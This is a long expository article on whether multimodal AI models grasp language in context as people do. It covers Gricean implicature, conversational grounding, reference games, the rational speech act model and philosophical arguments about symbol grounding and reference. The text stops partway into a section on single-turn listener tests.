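# Whether multimodal AI models understand language in context as people do

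## Language in context and the models tested on it

When two people talk, they put only part of what they mean into words. They also rely on what they can both see, what they said earlier, and their guesses about why the other person is speaking. Generative AI models now take in images and sound as well as text, and researchers have been testing whether these multimodal models understand language in context as people do. Most of the terms and several of the experiments in this research come from older work in philosophy, linguistics and psychology.

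Four mugs stand on a kitchen counter. One person holds up a blue one and asks, "Is this one yours?" The other answers, "Mine's the chipped one." Someone who can't see the mugs can't tell whether this means yes or no. It means no if the blue mug has no chip, and yes if it is the chipped one.

Linguists divide the explanation of this between semantics, which studies what words and sentences literally mean, and pragmatics, which studies how context and the speaker's intention add to that meaning. The unspoken "no" is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying. "The chipped one" is a referring expression, the words a speaker uses to pick out one thing, and it succeeds here only because exactly one mug has a chip. "Mine" and "this one" are perspectival words, whose reference depends on who is speaking and from where. If the first person said "mine", it would indicate a different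 owner, and anybody who cannot see the hand holding the mug cannot tell which mug "this one" refers to.

*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) lists the visible scene as one of six sources of context, along with social norms, the goals of a shared task, common knowledge, the conversation so far, and the participants' physical actions in a place. Its example is "it's nice out today", which can be an invitation to go for a walk, a comparison with yesterday, or a joke about the rain.

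### Grice's cooperative principle

Most accounts of implicature start from the work of the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he treated talk as a kind of rational joint action, like two people mending a car. Under his cooperative principle, speakers make each contribution fit what the shared purpose of the talk requires at that point. He sorted more specific rules, called maxims, into four categories.

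The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the purpose requires and no more. Someone who needs four screws expects four, "rather than two or six". Grice's best-known case is a teacher's letter for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. It praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

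The maxim of Quality is that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. If a man's friend has just sold his secret to a business rival and the man calls him "a fine friend", everyone present knows that the man does not believe it. They look for a related claim that he could believe, and the most obvious one is the opposite.

Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant". A driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so he implicates that too. In a similar example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other says "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes".

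The maxim of manner is to speak clearly, briefly and in order. A reviewer could write that Miss X sang "Home sweet home". If he writes instead that she "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to its score, readers wonder why he chose the longer description and conclude that the singing was dreadful.

The same steps occur in all four cases. The hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating, sees that the words alone fall short of some maxim, and looks for a belief that would repair the shortfall. The speaker counts on the hearer to find it. The answer about the chipped mug is relevant only if it lets the questioner rule the blue mug in or out, and the questioner can tell which by looking. Sometimes the shortfall comes from a clash between maxims. If a traveller asks where a friend lives and someone replies "Somewhere in the South of France", the reply gives him less information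 than he needs, presumably because a more exact answer would have been a guess. The traveller infers that the speaker does not know the town.

Two properties of implicatures matter for testing models. First, speakers can cancel them. The passer-by can add that he does not know whether the garage is open without contradicting himself. Second, Grice distinguished implicatures that depend on the particular occasion from those that a form of words normally carries. If a man says he went into "a house" and found a tortoise inside the front door, his hearers will think the house was not his own, whoever he is and wherever he says it. The inference from "some" to "not all" is usually put in the second class. A system trained only on text could plausibly learn such regularities, but it would need information about the counter to work out the implicature in the mugs example.

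### Two senses of grounding

Grice said that a hearer works out an implicature from the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, and background knowledge. He added that the speaker and hearer must both have all of this available, and must both know or assume that they do. Psychologists of language later built a theory around that condition and called its central process "grounding", a word that already had another use.

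Symbol grounding is the connection between words and the things in the world they stand for, such as between "mug" and mugs. Philosophers dispute whether a system that learned from text and images can have it. Conversational grounding is the process by which partners check that they have understood each other. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021) calls the two "perceptual" and "collaborative" grounding, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls them "referential" and "communicative" grounding. A machine could do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it might label every object in a photograph correctly but never find out which one its partner meant.

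People can learn a word through perception and conversation together. In an example from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), one person points at a flower and says "that's a Dahlia", and the other learns the word while seeing what it refers to.

Conversational grounding adds to common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) cites the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between communal common ground, which comes from nationality, profession and language, and personal common ground, which includes shared memories and commitments.

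Clark and Brennan's main point is that uttering a sentence does not put its content into common ground. In one of their recorded conversations, a man they call Alan asks a woman, Barbara, whether she and her husband have a car, and stumbles at the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On their account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he finished his sentence. A contribution has two phases, a presentation by one partner and an acceptance by the other, and acceptance requires evidence of understanding. That evidence can be an "uh huh", a nod, a fitting reply or unbroken attention. The partners stop when both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", and gossip requires less understanding than reading out a book's identification number.

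Speakers and listeners also keep their combined effort as low as they can. A speaker could refine a description until no listener could misunderstand it, but it often takes less work to offer a rough one and let the partner help. Clark and Brennan quote a player who had to identify an abstract figure and called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" By ending with the rising intonation of a question, the player invited the partner to confirm the description or offer a better one.

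The player was taking part in what researchers now call a reference game, an experiment in which one player, the director, describes a target and another, the matcher, must find it among alternatives. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) published the study as *Referring as a collaborative process*. Its figures were tangrams, which are made of simple geometric pieces and have no agreed names. Partners in such games tend to settle on a name and keep it. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark later called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular people about how to conceive of a thing and so how to refer to it. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) note that later research has mostly concerned the difficulties caused by breaking a pact and how far pacts are specific to the partner.

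Common ground depends on more than two people having the same information. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had directors arrange unusual figures with one partner and then with another. Directors came to use short names for the figures with the first partner, and they kept using those names if the newcomer had sat in on the first conversation as a silent participant. If the newcomer had not been a participant, directors referred to the figures less efficiently, even when the newcomer had heard the whole conversation and seen the figures.

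### The rational speech act model

Grice's theory predicts which interpretation a listener will favor, but not how strongly. The Stanford psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman made it quantitative. Their rational speech act model has three layers: a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a listener who reasons about the speaker. The formulas below for these layers slightly adapt the symbols in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021). Here u is an utterance and w is a state of the world, such as which face the speaker means.

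Literal listener: Lit(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) × P(w)

Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × (log Lit(w | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probabilities are found by calculating the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total, which makes them add up to 1. P(w) is the prior, how likely each state was before anyone spoke. true(u, w) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The speaker gains more from an utterance the better it leads the literal listener to the right state, and loses its cost C(u), which might grow with the number of words. The number α measures how strictly the speaker goes for the best option, so the literature calls it rationality. At α = 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best utterance.

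For example, a speaker might want to point out one of two faces, one with glasses and one with glasses and a hat, and can say only "glasses" or "hat". If the priors are equal, the costs are zero and α = 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel. The speaker then chooses each word with probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of picking the intended face after hearing it.

| | Face with glasses only | Face with glasses and hat |
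|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on hearing "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener, on hearing "hat" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "glasses" for this face | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "hat" for this face | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "glasses" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The 1/3 comes from the second column. For the face with both items, "glasses" has a value of 1/2 and "hat" a value of 1, so the speaker says "glasses" with probability 1/2 divided by 3/2. The pragmatic listener then compares 1 with 1/3, and dividing each by their sum of 4/3 gives 3/4 for the face with only glasses and 1/4 for the face with both. If the speaker had meant the face with the hat, she would probably have said "hat". *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) uses this game with a third, bare face, which "glasses" rules out, and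 reports that people in experiments tend to share the intuition.

The example responds sensibly to changes in its settings. Raising α to 2 makes the speaker favor the more informative word more strongly, and the listener's probability for the face without the hat rises from 3/4 to 5/6. If α stays at 1 but "hat" has a cost of log 2, which halves its appeal, the speaker's not saying "hat" is weaker evidence and the probability falls to 2/3. If there is no such cost, but the pragmatic listener already thought the face with the hat three times as likely while the literal listener in the speaker's mind kept equal priors, that prior would exactly cancel the evidence from the speaker's choice of word, leaving the probability at 1/2.

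The formula reflects Grice's maxims. Scontras and colleagues show that, with equal priors, the speaker's rule becomes a product of three factors: truth, which is zero for any false utterance (Quality); informativeness, which is 1 divided by the number of states in which the utterance is true (Quantity); and economy, which falls as the utterance takes more effort to produce (Manner). Relevance needs an extra term for the topic of the conversation.

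*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) was the first test of the idea. Participants saw small sets of geometric shapes and placed bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third also bet on the object, but heard only that the speaker had used an unknown word. The experimenters used this group's bets to measure how much each object stood out in its own right, and took that as the model's prior. The model's predictions correlated with the mean bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, because in many cases a word fits only one object or cannot fit another. With predictions of 0 and 100 removed, the correlation for listeners was still high, at 0.87.

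The model requires a list of everything the speaker could have said, which nobody has outside the laboratory. A real speaker could say "glasses, but no hat", and Goodman and Frank report that helpful speakers often add such redundant words. People also seem to do only a limited amount of reasoning about each other's reasoning. In several experiments, participants performed at chance when the solution required another round of it, though a more complex study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of its participants.

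### How a multimodal model is built and trained

Most of the systems tested are language models with extra inputs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers, where each position takes in information from earlier ones. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, and after each batch they adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable.

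Unlike the speaker in the formulas above, next-token prediction makes no reference to a listener. There is still an indirect reason to expect pragmatics from a network trained this way. People chose the words in its training text with readers in mind, and a network that predicts the text well should pick up traces of those choices.

A second network, called an encoder, converts images into vectors. A common design divides the picture into small squares, turns each into a vector, and mixes the vectors across layers, so that the vector for part of a mug's rim also holds information about the rest of the mug. Developers often train the encoder beforehand on pictures with captions, adjusting it until each picture's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A similar encoder processes sound in short slices. Some voice systems transcribe speech into text first,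 so the tone of voice never reaches the language model.

A small connecting network converts the encoder's vectors into the format of token vectors, so that the language model receives the pieces of the picture and the words of the question in one sequence. Some designs instead give the language model extra layers that look up the image vectors. In others, developers train a single network on text, images and sound from the start.

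Training then continues by next-token prediction, now on text that accompanies pictures. Fried and colleagues point out that in most captioning work, annotators described whatever they judged important in an image, without a listener who needed to tell it apart from similar ones. Such captions teach a model to recognize a mug in a picture, but give it less practice in identifying a chip that distinguishes this mug from others.

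After this stage, a model can continue text but does not yet answer questions reliably. Developers next train it on example conversations and then on human feedback. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. The raters mostly judge answers as readers. They seldom have to use the answers in a shared task, where vague or needlessly long ones would cause them problems.

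A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation does not change them. Instead, the earlier words and the vectors of any images or sound are kept in the context window, the input the model can process at one time. The software supplies this material again at each turn, usually reusing stored intermediate results to save computation. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software drops or summarises the oldest part. Some products also save notes from past sessions and insert them into new ones.

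So a multimodal model starts with a great deal of communal common ground, or at least text about it, but no personal common ground beyond what the record contains. The record may include everything a partner has said. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's outsiders had also heard everything, yet the directors still did not treat them as partners. We have to observe a model's behavior to learn whether it uses its record as a partner would, keeping to an agreed name and shortening it. The record also has gaps. In 2022 Fried and colleagues wrote that language models had "little, if any, direct access" to most of the context that enriches meaning. A photograph of the counter shows the chip, but it may not show which mug is in whose hand or where the speaker is standing.

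### What it would mean to reproduce human understanding

A claim that a model does or does not understand language in context as people do may be about its answers, its pattern of successes and errors, or the process that produces them.

It is easiest to check whether a model's answers match people's. Researchers count how often the model picks the face with only glasses and compare the count with the human baseline, which is people's score on the same task. A model can pass this test and still be unlike people. If listeners split their bets 3 to 1 in favor of that face, a model that picks it every time gets the "right" answer more often than they do, but its answers don't reflect their doubt.

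Matching people's pattern of responses is a stricter test than matching their overall score. It requires that the same items be hard for the model and for people, and that the model divide probability among the possible answers as people do. Frank and Goodman's correlations are evidence of this sort. Equal scores are not enough, because two listeners who each score 80 out of 100 may have failed on entirely different items, in which case both were right on only 60. Human failures follow a pattern of their own, as Goodman and Frank illustrate from work with children. Most five-year-olds in one study accepted that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them had, yet even three-year-olds show signs of working out implicatures in games like the one with the faces, where every alternative is in view. One proposed explanation is that the younger children can do the reasoning but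 do not yet reliably connect "some" with "all".

It is harder still to establish that a model uses the same process as people, partly because nobody is certain what the human process is. Grice required only that a hearer could work out an implicature, and allowed that people may grasp it intuitively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* reports an objection to his related account of meaning, that speakers and hearers "rarely, if ever" reason in the way he described. Goodman and Frank are similarly careful about their own formulas, which describe listeners who assume that speakers are rational, but real speakers work under time pressure, make errors and are often egocentric.

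A good fit to people's answers therefore doesn't show how people or models reach their answers. Someone could solve the game with the faces by choosing the object that has the named feature and the fewest others. This crude rule picks the face with only glasses without considering the speaker. With a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, however, the rule and the pragmatic listener differ on "blue". Both blue objects have two features, so the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The pragmatic listener gives 3/5 to the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

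## Arguments from theory: whether text and images are enough for meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think that even when a language model gives right answers, its words aren't about anything for the model. This would be a more drastic failing than following a crude rule like the one for the faces. Their argument is based on how the models learn, so high test scores don't refute it.

### Harnad's dictionary and Bender and Koller's octopus

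In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects a character to the thing it refers to, such as a dog or a mug.

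Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 1968 Terry Winograd built one at MIT called SHRDLU, which could obey "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks because Winograd had written into the code what "red" and "block" corresponded to. Harnad thought a better machine could instead tie its symbols to two kinds of stored sensory information: copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and the features that stay constant across a category. He expected neural networks to supply both. The image encoder of a multimodal model seems to be part of what he described.

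In his "Chinese room" argument of 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following a rule book. He concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) also attributes to him the claim that adding cameras and microphones would change nothing.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's worry to language models. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, "form", and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with a communicative intent that people can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means finding the intent. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this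 means posing with a hand tucked inside the coat, and can do so only by guessing what a photographer would want. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on expressions has nothing from which to learn the pairs.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus has no advice to give. GPT-2, a 2019 language model,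 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a version of A's plea.

Their practical prediction has held up poorly. In 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem* pointed out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. It therefore changes the story so that the islanders might never detect the octopus, which leaves only the question of whether its messages mean anything in themselves.

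A mathematical version of the argument bears more directly on context. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarize a proof by Merrill and colleagues about what a learner can get from the assertions in a body of text. If the language is transparent enough, in a strong technical sense, the learner can emulate its meanings. But if an expression such as "mine" or "this one" can have different values in different contexts, emulation can become uncomputable, meaning that no procedure succeeds in every case. The proof does not show how often a model will fail on ordinary English, and a model that can see who is holding the mug has more information than the learner in the proof.

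### What images add and what they leave out

Bender and Koller's argument assumes a language model trained only to predict strings. Their definition of form includes the pixels of written text but not a photograph of a coconut, so a model that has learned from photographs and captions falls outside the argument as they stated it. They also wrote that the octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical alternatives. A multimodal model can at least attempt this task, which is the matcher's job in a reference game.

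The pairs in M, however, join expressions to intents. A photograph captioned "the chipped mug" joins an expression to a thing, but doesn't show whether the writer was claiming the mug, complaining about the dishwasher or warning a guest. Training on images therefore links words to the visible world without supplying the intents behind them.

Adding images to training doesn't give a model a conversational partner either. Bender and Koller stress that a listener works out much of a speaker's meaning by combining the conventional meaning of the words with guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Children get to practice this. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, list what children have and text-trained models lack, including gesture, the melody of speech and joint attention (two people attending to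 the same thing together). They describe recent multimodal training as built on mappings between images and text, which falls well short of what children have.

Still, images may make the missing intent easier to recover. Text is full of explanations of why people said things, in novels, advice columns and transcripts of arguments. To the octopus, these explanations are only more form. But someone who already knows a few hundred Chinese words by sight can learn a good deal from a Chinese dictionary. If images tie enough words to things, a model might likewise learn about intents from the rest of its text. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a learner with no such starting point.

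### The case that models can refer

People constantly refer to things they have never perceived. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, and a pupil who has never seen an electron can still have false beliefs about electrons. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two arguments that build on this. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings in a model's training data are about particular things because people have used them to refer to those things. Koch, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, argues that a model's use of a name can inherit its reference through the chain of earlier uses, as a pupil's does.

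A problem with this view is that it makes reference very easy to achieve, since a photocopier also passes on the name "Napoleon". Rhee accepts that models inherit reference but thinks this leaves unexplained how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas when the context calls for it. The numbers inside the model have to distinguish the two. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, without perception, memory of events or responsibility for what they say.

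In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first published online in 2023, final version February 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what those numbers would need to be like to have meaning. They argue that most of what researchers call grounding connects one representation to another. A word can connect to a stored image, other words, a database entry or a conversation partner's concept, but this doesn't explain what the second representation is about. In their view, only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing itself, can settle that question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

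On their account, which draws on mainstream theories of mental representation, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and it must exist in its present form because carrying that information helped the system. The second condition explains how a state can misrepresent something. Evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and one that fires with no edge present misrepresents the scene. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so it cannot misrepresent anything.

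They argue that language models can meet the condition about information because the people who wrote the training text lived in the world and wrote about it. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows text prediction, can meet the condition about selection. When developers reward accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help the model get facts right. They suggest more tentatively that plain prediction is sometimes enough. Researchers have found that networks trained to predict legal moves in a board game encode the position on the board, in a way that affects the moves they output.

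Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that seeing and having a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. But like a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world, though its records would contain more information. For a multimodal model, the relevant question is what its training rewarded. A state selected for matching pictures to their captions may track what captions mention, which may not include a chip in the rim of a mug. Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent robot-control models more interesting, because training selects some of these models' states for producing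 actions that succeed.

Wolfgang Stegemann objected, in a comment on their summary of the paper, that a thermometer also correlates with temperature and understands nothing. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune industrial controllers for successful behavior. The thermometer is a good objection to the claim that models understand language, but the paper does not make that claim and says explicitly that states with content need not imply a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks how much referential grounding matters in that case. It matters somewhat, but not very much, for judging whether a model grasps what a partner means, because a model that can refer to the chipped mug still has to work out that "mine's the chipped one" means no.

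According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Anders Søgaard thinks a model can probably learn reference from raw text, because the higher-order statistics of co-occurrence are stable across languages and media. As an invented example, suppose that in a text model's vectors "mug" and "cup" have a similarity of 0.9, "cup" and "spoon" 0.6, and "mug" and "spoon" 0.4. An image model trained only on images sorts photographs into three unnamed groups. A and B have a similarity of 0.85, B and C 0.55, and A and C 0.35. The order of the similarities matches only if A is "mug", B is "cup" and C is "spoon", so the groups can be named without anyone labelling the photographs.

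There is evidence that vision models can, to a degree, be matched to language models without any paired examples. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that Schnaus and colleagues did this with ten categories. That gives about 3.6 million possible assignments, so all of them can be checked, and the best match was up to 100% correct. A version that can handle larger problems classified photographs in a standard ten-category test with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

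The method could not distinguish "mug" from "cup" if both were equally similar to "spoon", because swapping them would fit just as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something outside the network must pick out the one that fits our world. Ramidi and Scharp add that the shared structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions of human life on Earth. Only the first of these sources would be much of a problem for Søgaard's argument, which roughly requires text and photographs to agree because people made both while living in the same world.

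Xie and Alanwar report Ellie Pavlick's view that objections about missing symbols and missing grounding are premature until researchers have characterized the models' representations. This makes the question partly empirical, and one group has since tried to observe a link between words and scenes forming inside a network.

### Watching a link form inside a network

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch, so that nothing learned earlier could interfere. Their main data were transcripts of adults talking with young children, which include notes on the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for its use in scene notes and one for its use in speech, so the networks had to learn any connection between "book" in a note and "book" in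 speech.

They then tested 100 common nouns. For "book", the network received a note that the child had asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "book" as the next spoken word. They repeated the test with the wrong object in the note, such as a toy. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a more predictable word. The difference in surprisal between the two conditions shows how much the right scene helped. If the right scene doubled the probability of the word, the difference would be log 2, or about 0.69.

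The gap grew steadily during training in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and it also grew in a newer design called Mamba-2. It hardly appeared in the LSTM, an older recurrent design that has to compress everything it has read into a running summary. To check whether the networks had merely memorized which codes appear near each other, the researchers counted how often each word's two codes occurred in the same stretch of training text. These counts predicted the gap increasingly well early in training, then less and less well as the gap kept growing. So how often the codes occur together doesn't explain the later growth, though subtler statistics might.

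The most informative step was to switch off parts of the model. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads, and the researchers looked for heads that carried information from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word. They found these mostly in the middle layers. After 20,000 training steps, a 12-layer transformer had a surprisal of 4.77 on the target words. Switching off about seven such heads raised it to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. If surprisal was calculated with the natural logarithm, as is usual, losing those heads cut the probability of the right word by more than half.

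They repeated the work with real photographs and dialogues about them. The image encoder came from DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without any text, so no language could enter through it. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph that held the object. The link formed again, but more weakly. After 300,000 steps, switching off about 34 of the relevant heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. A surprisal of 7.69 means that even the intact network typically gave the object's name a probability of only about 0.05%.

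This is good evidence against the claim that predicting the next word can produce only links among words. The networks learned to use a particular region of a picture to predict a particular word, and the researchers could weaken the effect by removing the parts of the network responsible for it. But the tests covered nouns for visible objects and did not involve anything a speaker implied. Wu and colleagues say that one can also naturally read their experiments with transcripts as studies of how a network binds symbols to other symbols, since the scene notes are themselves text. In a full-scale multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023, they found attention heads with the same pattern but did not systematically switch them off, partly because of the cost. Outside researchers cannot run the experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, because it requires access to the models'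 parameters.

### Borrowed meaning, bodies and commitments

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé discuss the 2025 preprint of this experiment in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) and conclude that the experiment changes nothing important. In their view, language models get around the symbol grounding problem rather than solving it, because they work on text written by people who had already connected their words to the world. People who write that snow is white have seen and felt snow. The model learns that people write "snow is white", and a human reader then supplies the meaning of its output.

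They draw a diagram of two routes from a question to a statement about the world. On the human route, a person consults books and interprets them. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model produces a string, and the person interprets it. The diagram also includes an arrow for people's direct experience of the world, but none for models. They define a model as reliable if every statement that a reader draws from its output is among those that an ideally informed person could draw from good sources. If a good source lists light and carbon dioxide as things a plant needs for photosynthesis, and the model adds soil to the list, soil is a hallucination. They regard such errors as permanent features of the design because the model cannot check its output against the world.

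Their treatment of images is the weakest part of the argument. They count a photograph of a coffee cup as one more human-made representation, which gives a model richer secondhand material but no contact with cups. But a camera records a chip in the cup even if the photographer didn't notice it, and a written description doesn't. They answer that even robots process sensor data without having experience. Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière, raises the natural objection by asking how the potentials and chemicals in our own skulls acquire meaning. The diagram doesn't settle this, because its designers chose where to draw the arrow for experience. They themselves call it contentious whether a machine with rich enough senses and movements could one day ground its symbols.

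Others are more specific about what these models lack. Xie and Alanwar cite Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who think words get their meaning from experience that speakers share. They also cite Lake and Murphy, who think that models built on word statistics can match people's judgments of which words are similar but miss what people perceive, want and believe when they use them. For Floridi and colleagues, knowing the word "grasp" includes knowing what it is like to close a hand around an object and adjust the grip, or to be too weak to lift it. Xie and Alanwar also draw a comparison with people born blind, who learn from language much of what sighted people know about how animals look and differ from them most on color. This suggests a middle position, that language alone conveys a surprising amount but leaves particular gaps.

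Cameras or hands would not make a model accountable for what it says. Floridi and colleagues draw on the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, in whose tradition to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker can be asked for reasons, and other people may hold the claim against her if it turns out to be false. When a model's output earns a low reward during training, its parameters are adjusted, which Floridi and colleagues call optimization and not a response to a reason. They cite a case where Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to pay. Gubelmann thinks that training on human feedback already makes models participants in a practice governed by norms, and that this is enough for meaning on Wittgenstein's view that meaning is use. Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within such practices,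 but the models do not take part as agents.

This objection is closest to Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, in which the partners' purposes determine how much understanding is enough. A system with no purposes has no basis for judging when that point has been reached. Raters might supply a substitute by marking down confusing answers, but a rater who never acts on an answer may not notice having misunderstood it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition about selection suggests a more hopeful reply. If developers rewarded a model for getting a partner to pick the right object, some of its internal states would exist because they helped it to be understood. The model would then have something like a stake in being understood, at least in Coelho Mollo and Millière's functional sense.

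### What each side predicts

The holders of these positions seldom spell out what behavior they expect, but the arguments imply some.

| Position and holders | Behavior it implies | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on form alone cannot yield meaning: Bender and Koller | Text-only models break down when a new situation requires tying words to things. Models trained on images still do worse at working out why someone spoke than at naming what they see. | Reliable inference of a speaker's intent in situations unlike those in the training data |
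| Internal states can refer: Coelho Mollo and Millière | Some states track objects and facts, and changing such a state changes the answers to match. | Accurate answers from models in which nobody can find such states |
| Text structure can fix reference: Søgaard | Text-trained vectors line up with vectors from pictures, given few labeled pairs or none. | Alignment that disappears once researchers correct for the algorithms |
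| Models borrow human meaning: Floridi and colleagues | Models do well where people have written a lot and invent things elsewhere, whatever kinds of input they take. | Steady accuracy about details in view that nobody has described |
| Models have no stake in being understood: an extension of the argument about accountability | Models seldom check that a partner has followed, and let misunderstandings pass. | Repairs that cost effort and come at the right moments, without prompting |

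All of these views allow that a model can name the object in a photograph, so that ability does little to distinguish them. The mug example is a better test. To understand someone who answers "Mine's the chipped one", a listener has to use a detail of the scene, the question just asked and the speaker's reason for speaking. If models succeeded in many such cases, in scenes their training data could not have covered, that would be evidence against the view that they have no access to intent. It would be weaker evidence against Floridi and colleagues, who could reply that people have written about similar exchanges often enough for models to draw on them.

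Some of the claims cannot be settled by any such test. Searle stipulates that his room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so no answer could show that the room understands. The same is true of the octopus if the islanders never detect it. If understanding is, as Stegemann holds, something "no causal description exhausts", then experiments on a network's internal parts, like the one on attention heads, cannot settle the matter either. Whether a model can make a commitment depends partly on what people are prepared to do when it is wrong. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible, and a more fluent chatbot would not have changed that.

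## Single-turn tests of models as listeners

The simplest way to test a model's use of context is to give it the matcher's job in a reference game. Researchers take a description that one person wrote for another, show the model the objects the two people were looking at, and have it choose the one the writer meant. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time with three objects and 8.3% with twelve. The human baseline is usually the success rate of the original matchers.

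What a phrase refers to can depend on context even when the choices are three patches of plain color. Suppose the patches are sky blue, teal and grey, and the director types "the blue one". She probably means the sky blue patch, because she could have typed "teal" for the teal one. If the same teal patch sits beside a red one and a yellow one, "the blue one" means the teal patch. A listener who had only learned which shades count as blue would choose correctly from the second set but would have to guess in the first.

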